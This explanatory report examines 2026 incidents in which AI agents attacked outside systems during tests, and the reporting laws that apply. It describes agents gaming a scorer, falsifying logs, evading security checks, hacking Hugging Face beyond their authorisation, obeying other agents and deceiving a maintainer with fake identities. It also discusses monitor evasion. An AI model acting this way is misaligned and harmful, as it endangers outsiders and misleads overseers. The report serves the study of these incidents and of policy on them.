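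If the failure lies in the model, the remedy is different training. Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it found some suggestive episodes. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by saying that a website or application was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox. It was right, and nobody lost money. Treating uncertain surroundings as unreal may have worked in training and failed outside it, as running to the end of the level did for the coin agent. But such episodes became rarer as training went on, so the training was not obviously rewarding them.

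Anthropic had also left out some training tasks that might have helped. These *alignment environments* were designed to teach a model where to stop. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few alignment environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, perhaps partly because its training also penalised unnecessary questions. Anthropic released that version, and now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

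For a later comparison, the researchers went back to a point midway through training and continued from there with a wider set of alignment environments. A language model then scored each version's biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10:

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point, midway through training | about 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | about 4.1 | 4 |
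| Version with more alignment environments | about 2.8 | 2 |

The ordinary training had already lowered the average by about 1.1 points, and the version with more alignment environments finished another 1.3 points lower. This supports the diagnosis of a tendency in the model, since the scores changed with training while the tests stayed the same. It is less direct evidence that the extra training would have prevented the break-in, because the scores come from simulations that researchers designed to provoke biased reasoning.

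Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being tested.

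The simulated tests are hard to interpret because they could make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. Volkswagen's cars behaved better when their software recognised a test, but a model may behave worse when it treats its situation as unreal. The newer models did severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these tests. Järviniemi and his co-authors advise evaluators to count such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model states that it is in a simulation. That seems right for models that also state this when they are not in one.

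### METR's questions

Two days before the July report, METR published a guide to how independent researchers could investigate incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder, the first group of questions is about what happened:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did it take active steps to deceive people, or did several copies collude?
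- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

The second group is about causes. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably deal with the cause. To answer, investigators would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they could also retrain a model without parts of the data to see what effect those parts had. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

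Anthropic's September report answers most of the first group of questions. Anthropic found no coordination between copies and no attempt to evade oversight, and it used simulations to explore what the models might do elsewhere. The report only partly answers the second group, because Anthropic did not find the root cause and its evidence about the remedy comes from simulations.

Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. On November 23, more than ten weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, METR's list of updates included two reviews of the company's August risk report but nothing on the break-ins. The agreement allows for extensions, so the delay is not suspicious in itself. For now, the fullest account of why the models attacked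 comes from the company that trained them. The closest thing to an outside check is AISI's study, which covers only Mythos 5's conduct in a different incident.

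## The attack on Hugging Face: agents that knew and concealed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack had led Anthropic to search its own records. The attack was larger than what Anthropic found, and outsiders did get to examine it. Many of OpenAI's agents continued even though they wrote that they were attacking a real company outside their assignment, whereas the Claude models had mostly treated their targets as simulated or as part of the exercise.

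### From a request for help to 700 attackers

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and of a research model that it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, as in the Claude exercises. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and offline, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

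*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. On July 8 an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents used to obtain software. Others found the note and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of the research model. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the board.

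The agents showed little interest in Hugging Face at first. Early on July 11 one of them found a way in, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, the day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day.

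### Tasks that nobody could solve as instructed

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve with the intended vulnerability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If agents discussed *D* tasks in all, they discussed a fraction 0.93*D*/198 of the unsolved tasks and 0.07*D*/700 of the others. The ratio is

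(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47,

so a task that had defeated every model was about 47 times as likely to come up. Some of the 198 may be merely very hard, but such a large ratio is difficult to explain by a general taste for hacking.

Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about it.

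Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive:

| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
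| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same model classified about 60 of the agents as motivated mainly by understanding the scorer, and about 30 as motivated mainly by finding solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not deter an agent that already has them.

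Misspecification explains part of what happened. OpenAI set tasks that agents could not complete as instructed and gave them no safe way to give up. Its scorer also checked less than its instructions required, but the agents did not know this. They believed the scorer enforced the instructions, and they tried to defeat it. A better reward would have stopped the agent that flipped the Lego block, but believing that a better reward was already in place did not stop OpenAI's agents.

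The agents' training had probably encouraged this. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and for the code that graded the work, had become more common, and that the training had reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in other settings, where they had permission.

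The agents cared about their test score even though the test was not part of their training and passing would earn them nothing. Cotra argues in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, that an AI that tried hard only when it believed it was in training would be useless to customers, so a company would keep training until it had one that tried hard everywhere. On this account, the persistence that customers want also kept these agents working on impossible tasks.

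### "Task impossible, peers doing it"

OpenAI had clearly instructed agents to use only the intended vulnerability. The investigators examined between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood this, and found that agents often described their own conduct as unintended. None concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack on the target program's server but not on Hugging Face. Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

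On the Model Penal Code's scale, this is worse than anything the Claude models did, if the scale applies to machines at all. The agents broke in on purpose to get information about the scorer, and many knew they had no permission. They rarely considered the trouble they caused Hugging Face, which was a side effect.

A few agents refused, including one that saw others taking over Hugging Face's servers and called it clearly unethical. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes another that avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines because of the ethical risks but kept using its stolen access. The agents' scruples were sometimes inconsistent. While two agents were taking part in the break-in, one asked the board whether it might send a researcher a polite email requesting access to a dataset. The other vetoed the idea as social engineering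 (manipulating people to get access), and the first obeyed.

None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no user to tell. By then they had internet access and could have sent an email.

Agents treated one another as authorities. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI lists this adoption of other agents' goals as one of four patterns of misalignment in the incident, along with reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication.

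Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the other agents. They wrote about "sacrifice" and "the collective", which makes them sound more selfless than they were. Many recruits had little time left, or believed the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen a flag obtained the wrong way. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment backed out of a riskier version when it judged the danger to its own run outweighed the benefit. Even so, some agents were no longer working mainly on the task OpenAI had given them.

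On their early visits, the investigators could not tell whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes had any effect or was a kind of play-acting. Language models pick up such phrases from human writing, so the phrases alone may prove little. The investigators later traced particular projects from message to message and found that agents often did wait when told to, take over abandoned work and build on one another's results. That is better evidence because it compares what the agents wrote with what they did next. The coordination was far from perfect. Agents got in each other's way, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

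### Hiding from a scorer or from people

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale.

Whenever an agent explained why it wanted to falsify its record, its reason was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often planned how to avoid automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They seldom wrote about hiding from people, and in the clearest examples those people were outsiders. One agent, for instance, gave malicious code a harmless description before submitting it to Hugging Face. The agents did not tamper with their chains of thought, where anyone who looked could read about the cheating.

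The agents were not hiding from people, which matters a great deal to an overseer. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, they flagged the activity, which they could do only because the agents reasoned openly. The company says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

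Cotra doubts this openness will last. She points out that the agents got their ideas for fooling the scorer from a paper about the test. She thinks that if the paper had described human reviewers, the agents would probably have worked just as hard to deceive them. The same models write poetry and give relationship advice, so they know a lot about people. Her prediction is plausible but untested. The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either.

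The difference matters less to whether there was a betrayal, because people rely on a scorer's results. OpenAI runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a false pass would have misled the people deciding. In a hacking test, it would have made the model look more dangerous and probably led to more caution, while the same trick in a test of safe behaviour would have led to less caution.

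The case also exposes a weakness in the functional definition of deception, which requires a false signal to benefit its sender. The check that the agents feared did not exist, so they gained nothing and, by that definition, did not deceive the scorer. But they were trying to, and only their written reasoning shows it. A tester who looks only at effects will miss failed attempts like this one, which may be the best warning that a later attempt will succeed.

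### What six days could establish

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their agreement did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

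They nearly missed most of what the agents did. When they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. OpenAI then gave them a broader set, which accounted for over 90% of the activity. Much of their account comes from the final visit.

The investigators did not have time to read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and summarise them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had.

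The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people depends heavily on this reader. Suppose that *k* transcripts contain a serious attempt to do so, and that the reader notices each with probability *r*. If it notices them independently, the chance that it misses all of them is

(1 − r)^k.

If there were five such transcripts and the reader notices half of such cases, the chance that it misses all five is about 3%. If it notices only one in ten, the chance is 59%. If it has a blind spot for one kind of concealment, or is covering for the other agents, it could miss every case, however many there were. The investigators' search is therefore good evidence that this behaviour was not common and obvious, but weak evidence that it never happened.

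OpenAI's own report covers a longer period and draws on more data, but the company was describing its own failure. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped it check its findings. The agreement between OpenAI's report and the outside investigation is only partial confirmation. The outside investigators did not see the report before it came out, but OpenAI supplied the data for both accounts and used the outside investigation in its own analysis.

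### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Many experts objected to the word "rogue" in July, before either report came out. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compared the agents to a dog sent after a ball with the gate unlatched. If the nearest ball is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would call it rogue. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, said that only humans have intent. The writer Cal Newport thought the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness.

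The later reports support the charge of sloppiness. OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to May 8, when a training task was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files that the agent could not reach. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and a message board grew from there. An internal team noticed activity on the board in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test that was using the board, and they said it did not need to be stopped. The agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests on July 7, but the agents had a new board the next day.

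Buckley's comparison has held up less well. His dog had not been told to stay in the garden, whereas OpenAI had told its agents which vulnerability to use, and many of them acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had already made a similar reply to the view that the system simply did as it was told, saying that breaking into someone else's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. He accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that goes far beyond what the developer intended, but not if it implies that the model developed malicious goals of its own. Woodward's description is even harder to accept because some agents risked their own tasks to help others, which nobody had asked them to do.

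Cotra considers the incident a major warning. Six months earlier, she says, a typical case of cheating involved one agent and lasted minutes or perhaps hours. These agents pursued projects for days, acquired access they thought might be useful later, and took risks for one another. She thought it quite likely that, unless security improved dramatically, agents would be able within six months to keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Platformer reported that the findings renewed debate about whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development.

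An OpenAI test provides some evidence against generalising from this case. It measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That suggests the behaviour depends strongly on the setting. But companies also use agents internally without all of those protections, as OpenAI was doing in July. The behaviour also does not seem to depend on asking a model to hack, since the note of May 12 came from an agent that needed a file about proteins. Cotra thinks the impossibility of the tasks mattered more than their subject, though the investigators could not test this by giving the research model impossible tasks of other kinds.

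OpenAI called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and the incident a "warning shot". Its technical report also says that the actions were unintended and a "byproduct" of trying to solve the tests. OpenAI did not intend the actions, but "byproduct" is misleading. It suggests a side effect, like the heat from an engine, when the agents chose the break-in as a step towards passing the test.

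"Misaligned" is the best of these words. It does not suggest a rebellion, and it still allows us to blame the company for running the tests without adequate monitoring. It also suggests that the models need different training, which stronger containment would not provide. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If the agents had simply misunderstood what they were allowed to do, clearer instructions might have been enough.

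### Invented people

The UK incident involving Mythos 5 took place in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 researched the volunteers who maintained an open-source project, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve its malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. It has found no evidence of resulting harm.

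Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe it could not solve the exercise as intended. Impossible tasks had similarly led OpenAI's agents to act as they did. But AISI's agent behaved the same way in other runs, where it had everything it needed. AISI could not say with confidence when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

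The two incidents differ in what the agents had permission to do. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid manipulating people. The agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's systems. Mythos 5 deceived an outsider, not its overseers, so its conduct does not clearly count as subversion in the sense used here. Its deception was arguably worse than most of what OpenAI's agents did, because it had a human victim, while they were mostly trying to fool a program.

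Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, rejected the word "rogue" here too. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She worries the word obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Her argument is stronger here than in OpenAI's case, because no explicit rule forbade what AISI's agents did. Hobbhahn was more troubled that agents from several developers kept choosing routes nobody had authorised. He said the developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this and still cannot do it.

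Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought people were lumping together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, while AISI had deliberately given its agents one. He thought that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents properly, and he wants people to take responsibility for what their agents do.

Monitoring would have helped AISI stop the agent sooner, but it would not have helped the maintainer recognise the deception. AISI could read the agent's transcript afterwards, while the maintainer had only the code and the messages, and no way to check whether the people who sent them existed.

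## California's SB 53: a law that treats deception and loss of control differently

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but California requires AI developers to report some incidents. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the Act, a model's deception of its developer can require a report even if no one has been hurt, whereas a developer's loss of control over a model generally requires one only if it has caused death or injury.

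### Four kinds of incident

The Act applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Clause | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
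| 2 | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| 3 | The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| 4 | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the manner must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

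So a loss of control that injures nobody can be reportable, but only if the losses are enormous. The second clause would apply if a runaway model destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone. If the model instead stole $900 million, the developer would apparently have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived it.

The fourth clause excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers who design a test to tempt a model into deceiving them, like the chemistry test with the planted note, don't have to report the deception. Without this exception, the laboratories that looked hardest for deception would file the most reports. But "this behavior" means deception, so on the plain wording the exception doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else. The other three clauses have no exception for evaluations.

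### Fifteen days and a million dollars

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The Act exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see them, but from January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

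The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. All frontier developers have to report, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. By comparison, Volkswagen's criminal penalties for its diesel fraud were $2.8 billion. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency.

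Large developers have other duties that could bring a deceptive model to the state's attention even if no incident occurs. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that get around oversight inside the company. They must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### Why report a deception that hurt nobody?

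The legislature says reporting is meant to let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the Act as a way to produce evidence about risks, which can then guide later policy. The state relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

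A model that deceives its developer corrupts the information this arrangement depends on. The developer passes on test results it believes, but they may be worthless if the model recognised the tests. Deaths and injuries are also much harder to overlook than a falsified log, so the government is more likely to hear about them anyway.

Much of this reasoning applies equally to loss of control. An escape that does no harm is still a warning, as the blown fuses on the Therac-20 were. If a rule had required reports only of injuries, nobody would have had to report the fuses. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even if they do no harm.

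The Act could have required evidence of increased catastrophic risk for loss of control, as it does for deception, instead of requiring an injury. One defence of the injury requirement is that "loss of control" is vague. An agent that keeps running for ten seconds after being told to stop has arguably escaped control, and the requirement spares the state reports of such trivial cases. But the Act doesn't define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", and for deception it relies on the risk condition to exclude trivial cases.

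### What a developer has to establish

To apply the third clause, a developer needs to know whether it lost control of a model and whether someone died or was injured as a result. It has to establish much more to apply the fourth. The model must have used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside any evaluation designed to elicit them, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

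Suppose that a developer considers each of these four points 70% likely. If they are independent, the probability that all four hold is

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

The developer could reasonably think that each point is probably satisfied but that the incident is probably not reportable, because all the points must be satisfied at once. In practice the points are likely to be related, which would raise the probability that all of them are satisfied, though never above 70%. Arnold and Llerena object to making a basic report depend on several contested conditions at once. This clause requires a company to have information before filing that the report itself is supposed to produce.

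Fifteen days may not be long enough to find out whether a model was deceptive. Anthropic took six weeks to replace its first published diagnosis of the Claude break-ins with a less favourable one. The Act lets a developer amend a report, but a company that saw no deception at first would not have filed one.

The clause also gives companies a reason to prefer that their engineers blame a badly configured test rather than deception by the model, since only the second finding might have to be reported. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may similarly do fewer or less rigorous risk assessments if their reporting duties depend on them.

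How courts read the words "to subvert" affects what a developer has to investigate. If the words require the model to have had a purpose, the developer has to examine its reasoning and perhaps rerun it with altered evidence. If they require only an effect, the developer can compare the model's report with the logs and ask whether the difference kept overseers from stopping the model. The second reading is easier to apply, though it would include some innocent behaviour, such as the simulated hand that hovered in front of a camera. The requirement of catastrophic risk would exclude most of those cases.

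### Applying the Act to the incidents of 2026

At a hearing of the state assembly's privacy committee on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the Act did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the Act.

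The Act's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, was designed to elicit hacking. This is hard to reconcile with KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which states that the Act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena, who reviewed the clauses in July, also thought the attack arguably fell outside the exception.

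| Incident | Known death or injury | Deception of the developer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | None | Some agents falsified records and planned to evade OpenAI's security checks | Arguable under clause 4 |
| Claude models break into outside systems during Anthropic's tests | None | Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence | Not reportable |
| Mythos 5 invents people to pressure a software maintainer during AISI's tests | None | The person it deceived was an outsider | Not reportable |

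In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had mostly been trying to fool an automated scorer, which may or may not count as one of OpenAI's "controls". Some agents also planned to evade security checks, and those checks certainly count as monitoring.

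The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did little financial damage, so it fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the Act lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe, and about 700 agents had just taken part in one. The case was closer than Snow's answer suggested, though the state's conclusion is defensible, because the *deception* has to demonstrate the increased risk and the agents falsified their records only on a small scale.

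SB 53 excludes Mythos 5's invented people more clearly, and this exclusion is odder. The fourth clause covers only deception of the developer, so a model can deceive any number of strangers without triggering it. That fits a law about whether companies can supervise their models, but a member of the public might expect a law on AI deception to protect the public.

Another disclosure may come closer to what the legislature had in mind. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. But agents that were able to disable monitoring may not have done so, and an agent could disable it openly, without deceiving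 anyone.

### Proposals for a wider law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would define such an incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition requires no injury and mentions neither deception nor loss of control. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident and probably most of the Claude break-ins. It would not cover a model that misled only its own developer, so it would be a useful addition to the fourth clause but a poor replacement for it.

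Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on what the government could learn from an incident. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a security failure. Deception would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary. They accept that wider reporting would be more burdensome, and suggest periodic reports for less urgent incidents and a simple notice while a company is still containing an incident. The same gap exists in New York and Illinois, which have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident.

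Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. Those might have helped more than a different definition, because even when SB 53 requires a report, the report doesn't have to contain much more than a date and a paragraph.

Separately from SB 53, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, citing the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment and lacked proper oversight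 when testing models it knew to be dangerous.

Yet the complaint uses the models' behavior as evidence against OpenAI, alleging that the company knew the models could take deceptive and adversarial actions to complete their tasks. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### The European rules

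The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition doesn't mention what the system was aiming at or whether it hid anything. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies, published in 2025, adds deadlines of two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms.

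These rules set a much lower threshold for harm than California's and give deception less weight. In Europe, a model that stole personal data might trigger a report under the clause on fundamental rights, even if nobody was injured. Falsifying logs alone probably would not trigger one.

Deception and motive matter at an earlier stage in Europe. The code requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, which it describes as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception and misalignment with human intent among the possible sources. A European company therefore has to look for a deceptive tendency before releasing a model, even though finding one would not in itself be a serious incident.

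Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report of December 4, 2026, said that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI under these rules as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the law's research exemption covered testing before release. If they are right, Europe has the same difficulty as California, since the most capable models may do harm at that stage.

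### Risky agents without intentions

Some legal scholars would rather not make liability depend on a machine's motives. Criminal law, copyright and free speech law often make liability depend on intention, but Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that present AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If the law requires intention, a company might escape liability by having a machine do what would be unlawful for an employee.

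American libel law illustrates the danger. A politician who sues over a false statement generally has to prove that whoever made it knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a bribery accusation, perhaps no human knew about it, and the chatbot's state of mind, if it has one, is obscure. The politician could lose even though the accusation was false and widely read.

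Ayres and Balkin's remedy is objective standards, which judge conduct by whether it was reasonable instead of by what anyone had in mind. In a shorter version of the argument on an Oxford University law blog, they add that the law should regulate the people and organisations that design and use AI programs, since the programs themselves are not the responsible actors. It should also make companies bear the cost of the risks they impose. Under their approach, the law could also judge a company's decision to use AI at all.

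This approach clearly helps people seeking compensation. Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI had run a dangerous test carelessly, not what 700 agents believed. The approach also works for a radiation machine, which has no aims, and it resembles the American rule that identifies a defeat device by its effect on emissions.

An objective standard still has to take account of the hazard. Reasonable precautions against a faulty turntable differ from reasonable precautions against an agent that looks for gaps in its monitoring. Similarly, under traditional rules on dangerous animals, an owner who knows that a dog tends to bite has to take more care than one who doesn't, and the court never asks whether the dog meant harm. Ayres and Balkin could accept a machine's tendencies as evidence in this way, as California already does in its complaint against OpenAI.

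### When a machine's aim might count

Daniel Gervais and John Nay want the law to go further. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), they point to experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies that nobody had given them. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, and apply them to recent cases, including claims that a chatbot's provider was responsible for a death.

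They separate three questions to avoid the usual objection that a machine with legal intentions would need legal rights. Status is whether something is a person in law, attribution is how the law assigns intent and responsibility, and governance covers liability rules, regulation and insurance. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they are content to reserve status for humans and entities the law designates as persons. Attribution "can operate without status", and responsibility would fall on developers, deployers or users.

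Corporations offer a partial precedent, since courts have long attributed intentions to companies, which have no minds. But a company's intention usually comes from its employees, as Volkswagen's intention to cheat came from its supervisors. Nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face, so a court that found the attack intentional would have to find the intention in the AI agents and hold the company responsible for it.

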